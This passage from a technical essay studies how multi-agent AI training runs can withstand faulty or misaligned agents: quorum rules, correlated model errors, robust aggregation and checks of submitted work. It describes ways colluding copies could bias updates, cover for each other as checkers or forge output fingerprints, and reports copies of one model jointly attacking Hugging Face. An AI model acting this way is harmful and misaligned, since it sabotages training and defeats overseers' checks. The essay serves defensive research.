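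Now suppose that two agents from other families might fail along with a family. One fail-prone set could contain all of A and two agents from D, another all of B and two more from D, and a third all of C and D's last agent. Together these sets cover every agent, so Q3 fails. In general, four families can tolerate the failure of one family and any e agents in the others only if the smallest family has at least 3e + 1 members. This is the one-third bound applied to the smallest family.

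The result improves if the extra faults cannot all fall in the same family. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (Alpos and Cachin, 2020) gives an example in which machines differ in location and operating system, and machines that share either can fail together. In a training run, the equivalent would be five operators who each run one agent from each of four families. If one family and one operator fail together, the family's five agents and the operator's three agents from other families are faulty, which makes eight in total.

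A two-level rule can withstand this failure. A decision passes if at least three families support it, and a family supports it when at least four of its five agents vote for it. After the failure, the other three families still have four honest agents each, so they can decide without the faulty ones. For two conflicting decisions to pass, at least two families would have to support both, and at least three agents in each of those families would have to vote for both. At least one of those families has no more than one faulty agent, so an honest agent would have to vote for both decisions, which honest agents never do.

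This rule needs as few as twelve votes and withstands eight faults in that pattern, two more than the one-third bound allows in general. But it handles scattered faults less well. If two agents in A and two in B stop voting, neither family can reach four votes and the run stalls, whereas it would continue under the ordinary quorum of fourteen. The choice between the rules depends on whether the organiser is more worried about failures of whole families and operators or about unrelated faults.

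Rules of this kind are practical. Alpos and Cachin wrote them as nested threshold formulas and added them to HotStuff, an existing agreement protocol. With up to 40 machines, the formulas caused no significant slowdown.

Participants may disagree about what belongs on the list. For example, the owners of C's agents might distrust A more than B's owners do. Cachin and Tackmann let every participant choose its own fail-prone sets, but Amores-Sesar and colleagues proved that whenever agreement is possible with private lists, a suitably constructed common list would tolerate the same failures. The organiser can therefore publish one list for everyone.

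### How separate are different models?

A list of fail-prone sets is useful only to the extent that the boundaries between the sets are accurate. Engineers faced a similar problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the versions' outputs. The method's predicted reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

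Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with a trusted version's. The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

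Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced fewer than one. On two cases eight programs failed, which is the most faults the one-third bound allows among 27 participants.

All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong. They also warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work.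 In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

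Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. But if no more than fifteen of the 48 programs had ever failed on the same case, the average for groups of three could not have been higher than 97. So on some cases at least sixteen programs failed together, despite differences in model, agent system and language. The one-third bound for 48 participants allows only fifteen.

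Larger comparisons of language models also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

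This measure doesn't include how often two models are wrong at the same time. Two excellent models could give the same wrong answer every time they both err, yet rarely err together. But when they do, a wrong answer is likely to get several votes, so a voting threshold needs to allow for shared mistakes as well as Byzantine faults.

Kim and colleagues also examined what makes models' errors similar. On the Hugging Face data, a shared base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer by 6.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An organiser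 who grouped models by company would have put them in different families.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, and the paper's similarity measure corrects for this. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so their results would match 82% of the time by chance. If the results actually match on 91%, the similarity score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independence and a perfect match. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that each model assigns to its answers. Because of the trend towards similar mistakes, an organiser who picks the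 best model from each developer may get less diversity than the number of developers suggests.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even stronger link. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Part of that correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The models face the same outcomes, so two that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of common flaws than it appears.

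These studies imply that the organiser has to demonstrate independence between families. *The Honest Quorum Problem* treats differences in identity, provider or prompt as hypotheses about independence, not proof of it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* treats the correlation between validators that share a model family, prompt template or document collection as potentially high unless test data justify a lower estimate. An organiser could apply this approach by giving every candidate model the same questions before the run and placing models that make nearly identical mistakes in one fail-prone set.

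### The effective number of agents

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, summarise correlation as an equivalent number of independent agents. If N agents have an average error correlation of ρ between pairs, their effective number is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The formula for N_eff comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's error has variance σ², the average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N. A correlation of ρ between the agents' errors multiplies this by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. N_eff is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance. It approaches 1/ρ as N grows, so beyond a certain point extra copies barely increase it.

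In the main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet in a market on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy and the equivalent number of independent agents stayed roughly flat as the number of copies increased from five to forty.

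The agents could see the market price before betting, so they might have been following one another. But when Begin and colleagues ran copies of four models separately, the correlation between copies of the same model was nearly as high, at 0.68. Between different models it was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

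Much of the similarity appeared during preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the kinds of answer people prefer. In the open Tulu 3 models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Developers use such training to align models, so trying to improve each agent can also make a group of them less diverse. The evidence covers only questions with two possible answers and models that are small by late-2026 standards.

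In the 8/6/6 run of twenty agents, 58 of the 190 possible pairs share a family. With these correlations, 0.68 within families and 0.40 between them, the average correlation is 0.48 and the effective number of independent agents is about 2.0. Splitting the twenty into four families of five would raise that number only to 2.1, although in the earlier calculation the same change cut the chance of exceeding f from 5.2% to 1.4%.

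The two measures can differ this much because the average correlation doesn't determine how many agents fail at once. Consider two runs of twenty agents in which each family again has a 5% chance of failing as a block, independently of the others. One run has four families of five, and the other has one family of nine, one of three, one of two and six agents that each have their own model. Both contain 40 pairs that share a family, so both have an average correlation of 40/190, or 0.21, and an effective number of 4. But the chance of more than six faults is 1.4% in the first run and 5.0% in the second, because the family of nine exceeds the limit whenever it fails.

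To estimate the risk of a mass failure, an organiser therefore has to look at the whole distribution of failures. Begin and colleagues plotted this distribution for their ten agents. All ten were right, or all ten were wrong, much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

In the formula n ≥ 3f + 1, n is the actual number of participants, not the effective number of independent ones. With twenty copies, the protocol withstands any six Byzantine members, even if the group is equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters.

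### When copies acted together

These studies all measure mistakes, and shared mistakes don't prove that copies would share misaligned aims. An incident in July 2026 provides more direct evidence about misbehaviour. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, and many of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of a single model.

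If those 1,200 agents had been running an agreement protocol, it could have tolerated at most 399 Byzantine members, since tolerating 400 takes 3 × 400 + 1 = 1,201 agents. About 300 more agents than this limit joined the attack. But the agents were not training a model or voting on anything, so the comparison shows only how large a coordinated group of copies can become.

Shared weights are one possible explanation, but the agents also had similar tasks, exchanged messages and assigned work to one another. METR's investigation did not separate these influences. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 were only those that used the message board, so 700 out of 1,200 is not an estimate of how often copies of this model misbehave.

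The incident is also evidence about the assumption that every copy of a misaligned model turns Byzantine. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. If each of family A's eight agents independently had a 58% chance of turning Byzantine once their model was misaligned, the chance that seven or more would turn would be only about 9%. But METR also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. At 90%, that chance rises to about 81%.

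Agents in a training run can communicate too, and copies may pass traits to one another through the training data they produce. An organiser who can't tell which percentage applies has good reason to put the whole family in one fail-prone set.

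## Combining model updates when some are wrong

Even if no more than f agents are Byzantine, the honest agents must combine twenty updates into one change to the model without knowing which updates to trust. Agreeing on the list of accepted updates ensures that they all combine the same ones, but some of those may be wrong. The problem is easiest to study with a trusted server, which receives one update from each participant, combines them and sends everyone the result.

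DiLoCo combines updates with a plain average, which lets any single participant control the result. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof. To make the average of n updates equal some value U, a participant sends n × U minus the sum of the other updates. Suppose nineteen agents send 1 for a particular weight and the twentieth wants the average to be −5. It sends 20 × (−5) − 19 = −119. Counting some updates more heavily than others doesn't help, since a Byzantine participant can scale its update to compensate. A participant that can't see the other updates can't hit U exactly, but it can still ruin the average by sending a large enough number.

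### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

An update contains one number for each weight in the model. Two common robust aggregation rules handle each weight separately:

- The median sorts the proposed values and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of them.
- The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest.

Both work for any f below n/2 (for example, up to nine hostile agents in twenty), and their results always lie within the range of the honest values. If a hostile value survives the trimming, at most f − 1 of the f values dropped below it are hostile, so at least one honest value is as low or lower. The same argument applies at the top.

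Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which compares whole updates. It measures the distance between two updates as the square root of the sum of their squared differences over all weights, and it has three steps:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours to get the update's score.
3. Apply the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

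With twenty agents and f = 6, each score covers twelve neighbours. If it covered all nineteen other updates, two Byzantine participants could exploit it together. One would send an extreme update that pulls the average far from the honest updates, and the other would send that average, which always has the lowest total squared distance to all the updates. The original rule requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows eight faults in twenty. The versions in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) count one more neighbour and work for any f below n/2.

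A single weight is enough to compare the rules. Suppose fourteen honest agents propose values evenly spaced from 0.9 to 1.1, so their average is 1, and six hostile agents all send the same value.

| Rule | Largest f for 20 agents | Result if the six send −10 | Result if the six send 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | −2.3 | 0.970 |
| Median | 9 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 6 | 9 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
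| Krum, f = 6 | 8 (9 if adapted) | 0.992 or 1.008 | 0.931 |

When the six send −10, the plain mean moves the weight in the wrong direction. The trimmed mean drops all six hostile values, along with the six highest honest ones, and averages the remaining eight. When the six send 0.9, they look like the lowest honest agent. The trimmed mean is unchanged, but the plain mean is now closer to the honest average. Krum does best when the six send −10, where two honest values tie for the lowest score. It does worst when they send 0.9, because the cluster there pulls its choice down to the third-lowest honest value.

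Robust rules therefore limit the bias but do not remove it. The six agents cannot push the trimmed mean below 0.954, whatever they send, but they can shift it by 0.046 in every round without sending an unusual value.

### How small errors add up

A shift of 0.046 does little harm while the honest updates average 1, because the model still moves in the right direction. The same shift matters more near the end of training, when the honest updates average zero and the model should stop moving. Subtracting 1 from every value in the example gives honest updates between −0.1 and 0.1. If the six hostile agents send −0.1, the trimmed mean is −0.046, and the model keeps drifting. It settles only where the honest updates average far enough above zero to cancel the bias, which is some distance from the best model.

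*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that if a rule ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, an attacker can keep the expected loss above its minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here δ is the Byzantine share, σ² is the variance of the random noise in honest updates, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all ignore this history.

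Their remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its own gradients:

mᵢ = β × (previous mᵢ) + (1 − β) × gᵢ,

where gᵢ is participant i's latest gradient. With β = 0.98, noise that is independent from step to step shrinks about tenfold, while a steady push in one direction keeps its full size. If the honest values in the example differ only because of such noise, their range narrows to about ±0.01, and the largest shift the six agents can cause falls to about 0.005. DiLoCo's own momentum doesn't have this effect because the method applies it after averaging. The remedy also requires the same participants to be Byzantine throughout. Attackers who could return under new identities each round would escape it, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering everyone in advance.

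Later work compares rules by a single number, κ. A rule has robustness κ if, whichever n − f participants are honest,

‖result − honest average‖² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest updates).

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that much of the earlier analysis using this measure was loose. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.75 for six faults in twenty. In this case, the older bounds put Krum's κ between 0.75 and 10.5, and the new ones put it between 1.8 and 10.2. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already proved a slightly adapted version robust by a related measure, and Bareilles and colleagues added the first bounds on MultiKrum's κ. When MultiKrum averages fourteen of the twenty updates, its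 κ is between 3.0 and 7.8.

### Peers without a trusted server

The limit of n/2 depends on the server, which sends everyone the same result and, on a synchronous network, receives updates from every working participant. Without a server, each agent has to combine whatever updates it has received. As with votes, it can't safely wait for more than fourteen of the twenty, and six of those may be Byzantine. Byzantine updates can then make up 43% of those it combines, even though only 30% of the agents are Byzantine. For honest updates to be in the majority, n − 2f must exceed f, so n must be greater than 3f.

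El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* that training together without a server is equivalent to a problem they call averaging agreement. In this problem, the honest agents' vectors must end up close together, and their average must not move by more than a constant times their initial spread. No algorithm can achieve this on an asynchronous network if a third or more of the agents may be faulty (n ≤ 3f, where f of the n agents may be faulty).

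Averaging agreement is deliberately weaker than the older goal of approximate agreement, which also requires every result to be a weighted average of the honest vectors. For a model with d weights, meeting that requirement with f faulty participants takes more than f(d + 2) participants in total. For DiLoCo's test model of 150 million weights, tolerating one fault would take more than 150 million participants.

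El-Mhamdi and colleagues gave two algorithms for averaging agreement. One reaches the limit of n ≥ 3f + 1:

1. Each agent sends its vector by reliable broadcast, in which agents relay what they receive to prevent equivocation.
2. Each agent collects vectors until it is sure of having at least n − f in common with every other honest agent.
3. It takes the trimmed mean of what it holds, dropping f values at each end for every weight.
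4. It uses the result as its input to the next round.

An agent that holds fourteen vectors and drops the six highest and six lowest values for each weight averages only the middle two. By the paper's formula, twenty agents with f = 6 need eleven such rounds to guarantee that their spread halves.

The other algorithm needs n ≥ 6f + 1, so it tolerates only three Byzantine agents in twenty. Each agent drops f of the vectors it received, keeping the subset that lies closest together, and averages that subset. With few Byzantine agents, the result is closer to the average of the honest agents' vectors than with the 3f + 1 algorithm, and the computation is faster. In tests with f = 1 and honest agents drawing on the same kind of data, it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7, while the 3f + 1 algorithm slowed it more than tenfold.

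On a synchronous network, the requirements fall to n ≥ 2f + 1 for the trimmed-mean algorithm and n ≥ 4f + 1 for the other algorithm. The 2f + 1 bound depends on a broadcast that prevents agents from sending different messages to different recipients. This broadcast requires signatures once a third or more of the agents are Byzantine.

Exact agreement on a list of updates doesn't restore the n/2 limit on a slow network either. The list may contain only fourteen updates, six of them Byzantine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also considered such agreement too demanding for models with billions of weights.

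### When honest agents have different data

Suppose the six agents of family C train on legal documents and the other fourteen on computer code. C's updates will differ from the rest because its data differs, but six Byzantine agents could send the same updates and claim to have trained on legal documents. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) states that Byzantine clients "cannot be distinguished from honest clients with outlying losses". This makes combining updates harder even with a trusted server.

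Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated the cost. Their theorem uses the following terms:

- **Lᵢ** is participant i's loss on its own data, and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of that loss.
- **L_H** is the average of Lᵢ over the honest participants, which training is supposed to minimise.
- **G and B** limit how far the honest gradients differ. For every possible model, the average of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L_H‖² over the honest participants is at most G² + B²‖∇L_H‖². Roughly, G reflects how far the participants' best models lie apart, and B how much their gradients differ in scale.
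- **μ** is the minimum curvature of L_H, which the theorem takes to be a smooth, bowl-shaped function.
- **ε** is the largest gap the algorithm allows between the final model's L_H and the lowest possible L_H.

An algorithm can guarantee a gap of at most ε, whatever the f Byzantine participants do, only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

The proof uses two groups of f participants whose data fit different models. Either group could be the Byzantine one, and the server receives the same messages in both cases. Any model the server returns is therefore far from the best model in at least one case.

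For twenty agents, the largest tolerable f is nine if B = 0, six if B = 1 and four if B² = 2. The one-third limit at B = 1 is unrelated to the one-third bound on agreement. With six Byzantine agents, increasing B from 0 to 1 also makes the minimum error ε four times as large.

Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, but similar limits apply to them. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, studied training on any smooth loss with a rule of robustness κ. The average squared gradient of L_H, which would approach zero in successful training, can remain as high as the order of

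κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

Momentum removes the σ² term but leaves the G² term, and the paper proves that neither bound can be improved in general. The best possible κ is f/(n − 2f), which makes the G² term fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f) and matches the theorem of Allouah and colleagues. In experiments with seventeen participants, four of them Byzantine, momentum helped in every case, but the results were still worse than training on the honest updates alone. Part of that gap appeared even without an attack, because a robust rule also discards useful honest updates.

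*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends the analysis to Muon, a newer training method. Its error bound also contains a term for differences between participants' data that no choice of step size or momentum removes. These results replace the more optimistic picture in early work such as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which assumed that all participants draw from the same data distribution and showed that the trimmed mean's error shrinks as each participant gets more data.

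Averaging updates in small groups before applying the robust rule makes the rule's inputs more alike, but this is only a partial remedy because one Byzantine member can corrupt a whole group's average. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), groups of two can cut the tolerable share of Byzantine agents from one half to one quarter. For example, if twenty agents form ten pairs, six Byzantine agents in separate pairs would corrupt six of the ten averages, a majority.

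### Two designs for larger runs

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, avoided the problem of differing data by giving every participant access to the same public dataset. Their design has no trusted server and assumes that fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine. Each step of training works as follows:

1. A public random seed determines which examples each participant uses. The participant computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash of it, so it can't change the gradient later.
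2. The participants cut their gradients into n parts, and each participant combines one part from everyone.
3. They check one another's combining with a test based on random numbers, which they generate jointly after everyone has committed to a result.
4. The same random numbers select a few validators, each of which recomputes another participant's gradient.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation. They ban the accused if the report is true and the validator if it is false.

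To combine the gradients gᵢ, participants use centred clipping. This rule looks for a point x at which the pulls of all the gradients balance, with no gradient allowed to pull harder than a limit τ:

Σ (gᵢ − x) × min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0.

In the single-weight example with τ = 0.2, the result is 0.914 if the six hostile agents send −10 and 0.97 if they send 0.9. Clipping limits the harm an attacker can do in each step, and the random checks limit how many steps it can take part in before the group bans it. Errors therefore don't have to build up indefinitely, as they do under a rule without memory.

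In the main test, sixteen participants trained an image classifier, and seven of them began attacking at step 1,000. The one-third bound would allow only five Byzantine participants. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping and two validators per step, which took up an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered its earlier accuracy after every type of attack that Gorbunov and colleagues tried. One validator was enough except against an attack that stays within the normal variation of honest gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues also trained a language model, ALBERT-large, on sixteen machines with seven attackers. It recovered too, but they did not test that attack on it.

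The design can exceed the one-third bound because it relies on signatures and time-outs. If a participant fails to send data on time, the one waiting for it can have both of them removed. The attackers lose at least one member each time, provided that only Byzantine participants miss deadlines. On a network with unpredictable delays, two honest participants could remove each other.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) is designed for much larger groups whose members want to keep their updates private. The system finds an approximate median through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each weight, every participant reports whether its value is at or below a proposed number. Small committees arranged in a tree add up the encrypted answers, and the committee at the top reveals only the total, with random noise added. If more than half the answers are yes, the median lies below the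 proposed number, so the next question covers the lower half of the range. A Byzantine participant can change each total by at most one, because the committees check that every answer is a 0 or a 1.

GISKARD needs a synchronous network and fewer than n/4 Byzantine participants. The median would tolerate almost half, but the committees' calculations require fewer than a quarter of each committee's members to be corrupt. The figures for a million participants are estimates from a model. At 1% Byzantine participants, the busiest member would exchange 722 times less data than in a design with one central committee. At 10%, the busiest member would still exchange about two terabytes to find the median of a single number, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of weights, which rules out large models for now.

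Touat and colleagues tested accuracy without the encryption on 100 participants, 25 of them Byzantine. When participants had similar data, GISKARD's median reached 97% accuracy on handwritten digits under one strong attack. When about half of the participants drew at least three quarters of their examples from one digit, accuracy fell to 18%. In a simulation with 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine, adding the privacy noise after aggregation usually gave better accuracy than having each participant add noise beforehand.

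### When the majority shares a bias

All these guarantees concern the average loss of the participants that follow the protocol. They don't cover a backdoor that leaves this loss unchanged, and copies that follow the protocol count as honest even if they all share the same bias.

Unlike the one-third bound, this theory relies on independence among the honest updates, though not among the faults. Blanchard and colleagues assume that every honest update is an independent estimate of the true gradient and is correct on average. Ruan and colleagues allow participants' data to differ but still assume that the noise in their gradients is independent. If copies of one model select or label training data with the same flaw, their errors point in the same direction and the assumption fails.

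Suppose families A and B share such a flaw. Their fourteen agents propose values from 0.9 to 1.1 for a weight that should not change, and the six agents in family C correctly propose 0. With f = 6, the trimmed mean drops all six correct values and returns 0.954, the same value as when the six were hostile and sent −10. The plain mean would be 0.70, which is closer to the correct value.

Karimireddy and colleagues saw a similar effect with no attackers. Half of their training images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and the rest showed the other eight. Models trained with the median or Krum learned only the two common digits. El-Mhamdi and colleagues likewise warn that filtering outliers may discard minorities with very different views.

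A better rule can't fully solve this. Bareilles and colleagues note that if n − f updates are identical, any reasonable rule should return their common value. In the run of twenty, that takes fourteen agents, which is exactly how many A and B have together. Without a server, fewer are enough. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that an agent which waits for q updates must adopt any value that at least q − f of them share, because all the others might be Byzantine. With q = 14 and f = 6, that is eight updates. If A's eight agents train on the same data with the same settings and send identical updates, any agent whose first fourteen updates include all eight must adopt A's update, although A makes up only 40% of the run.

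## Checking that submitted work was done as specified

Rules for combining updates compare each update with the others, so enough copies with the same fault can outweigh the other agents. A check instead compares an update with the work the protocol specifies. If honest agents can all recognise a wrongly computed update, they can discard it, and its sender does no more harm than a crashed machine would. A group of twenty agents can tolerate up to nine crash faults, but only six Byzantine faults.

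Checking can also work with far fewer honest participants than voting. A quorum takes fourteen votes out of twenty, but a single honest checker who finds an error is enough if the others can repeat the disputed calculation, however many agents vouch for the wrong result. Checking also helps with unusual data. Family C's updates from legal documents may look like outliers, but anyone with the same documents can confirm that C computed them correctly.

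The twenty agents must still vote, with a quorum of fourteen, on which updates the run accepts, because an agent can compute two valid updates, send one to family B and the other to family C, and pass every check on both.

### Recomputing a sample of the steps

The simplest check is to repeat the work and compare the results. Repeating all of it doubles the cost, so a checker can pick k training steps at random and repeat only those. If an agent falsified a share s of its steps, each step the checker picks is genuine with probability 1 − s. All k are genuine with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance of catching the agent is

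1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

| Share of steps falsified | 10 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 18% | 1,497 |

The last row corresponds to one false step in a DiLoCo round of 500. The formula slightly understates the chance of detection if the checker never picks the same step twice. Ten checks per round add only 2% to the computation. At that rate, an agent that falsifies a tenth of its steps in every round has about a 4% chance of going undetected for three rounds, but one that falsifies a single step will probably go undetected.

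As in the design by Gorbunov and colleagues, the agent must publish hashes of its work before it learns which steps the checker will pick. The checker needs the data, the random seed and the weights from just before each of those steps, so the agent has to store many checkpoints. A method called Proof-of-Learning saves effort by repeating only the stretches in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that genuine training changes them gradually. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on Proof-of-Learning.

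The formula assumes the checkers are honest. Suppose the run picks checkers at random from the other agents, and family A's copies cover for one another. Seven of the nineteen possible checkers for an agent in A are then useless. If the agent falsifies a tenth of its steps, thirty checks catch it with probability 86% instead of 96%. Drawing the checkers only from B and C raises the probability back to 96%.

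Checkers allow some tolerance for rounding, and a dishonest agent can hide small changes within it. If the tolerance is too tight, honest agents fail. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an honest agent has a 9.5% chance of failing at least one of 100 checks.

Random checks therefore work best against participants that skip work to save money. They are weaker against sabotage, because some attacks damage training within a few steps (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026, *SENTINEL*).

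### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, gives the same training job to two or more participants and examines their work only if they disagree. A referee with little computing power settles the dispute:

1. Each participant sends a hash of its final checkpoint. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, both participants send hashes of earlier checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that doesn't match. The participants rerun that stretch of training with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they have isolated a single step.
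3. They send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first difference.
4. The referee checks that both participants used the right operation and the right inputs. If they did, it repeats that one operation and rejects whoever got it wrong.

If at least one participant is honest, the referee accepts an honest participant's result. With three participants, this procedure can withstand two liars, while a majority vote can withstand only one.

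With twenty checkpoints at each level, the participants rerun less than 6% of the training during a dispute (1/20 + 1/400 + … = 1/19). The referee's single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Most of the extra computation comes before any dispute, because at least two participants must do the whole job and get results that are identical to the last bit. To make this possible, Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions on different graphics processors. It made training a Llama model with a billion parameters 67% slower on an A100 processor and 374% slower on an older T4. Two participants with A100s would therefore use about 3.3 times as much computation as one ordinary run. With exact matching, rounding causes no false alarms, though Arun and colleagues did not measure an overall false-alarm rate.

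Cryptographic proofs would avoid the duplicate work, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they need at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original task. Proving one training step took about 15 minutes for a network of 125 million parameters. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, describes rapid progress on proofs that a model produced a given answer, but lists assurance of training as future research.

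RepOps works at 32-bit precision and with one graphics processor per participant, so it doesn't yet suit runs where each has several. Users must also trust the referee. They have to set deadlines too, because a dishonest participant could otherwise stall by not answering, but an honest participant on a slow network might miss a deadline and lose.

The guarantee fails if all the participants are dishonest, and no dispute arises if they all submit the same wrong result. Arun and colleagues recommend choosing participants that are unlikely to collude or suffer related faults. Under the earlier assumption that each model family has an independent 5% chance of being misaligned, two agents from family A have a 5% chance of both being misaligned. For one agent from A and one from B, the chance is 0.25%, with the same amount of computation.

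### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

In reinforcement learning, participants generate answers, and the organiser wants to know whether they used the right model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check this. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers for each token it generates. Every 32 tokens, the participant records the 128 largest of these numbers and their positions in a 258-byte fingerprint.

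The checker runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the largest numbers it produces with the fingerprint. It can process the whole answer in one pass, which takes as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate it token by token. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding differences affect them least.

A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a set of digits. The checker accepts a fingerprint if no more than 38 of its 128 exponents differ and the digits of the numbers whose exponents match are close enough. Honest runs with different processors and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Adding a hidden instruction changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore had no false alarms and missed no changes. But they set the limits after measuring the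 honest runs, so the absence of false alarms would be more convincing on new data.

The tests covered large changes to the model or prompt. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning or small changes to a prompt are much harder to detect. A participant could also generate the answer with a model that needs less compute, then run the required model over it once to make a valid fingerprint.

*INTELLECT-2* used TOPLOC in a live run and added a test for that trick. The required model usually assigns high probability to the tokens it generates, but it assigns low probability to many tokens in text from a model that needs less compute. A formula based on each participant's address determined which questions it had to answer, so nobody could pick only easy ones. However, the only check listed for the rewards that participants reported is that they lie within set bounds, which might not expose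 a wrong answer marked as correct.

Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Trusted validators checked a random subset of submissions, usually within a minute. A participant whose submission failed the check lost its deposit and its place in the run. The organiser still had to trust the validators and the central cluster that computed the updates.

### Attestation by the hardware

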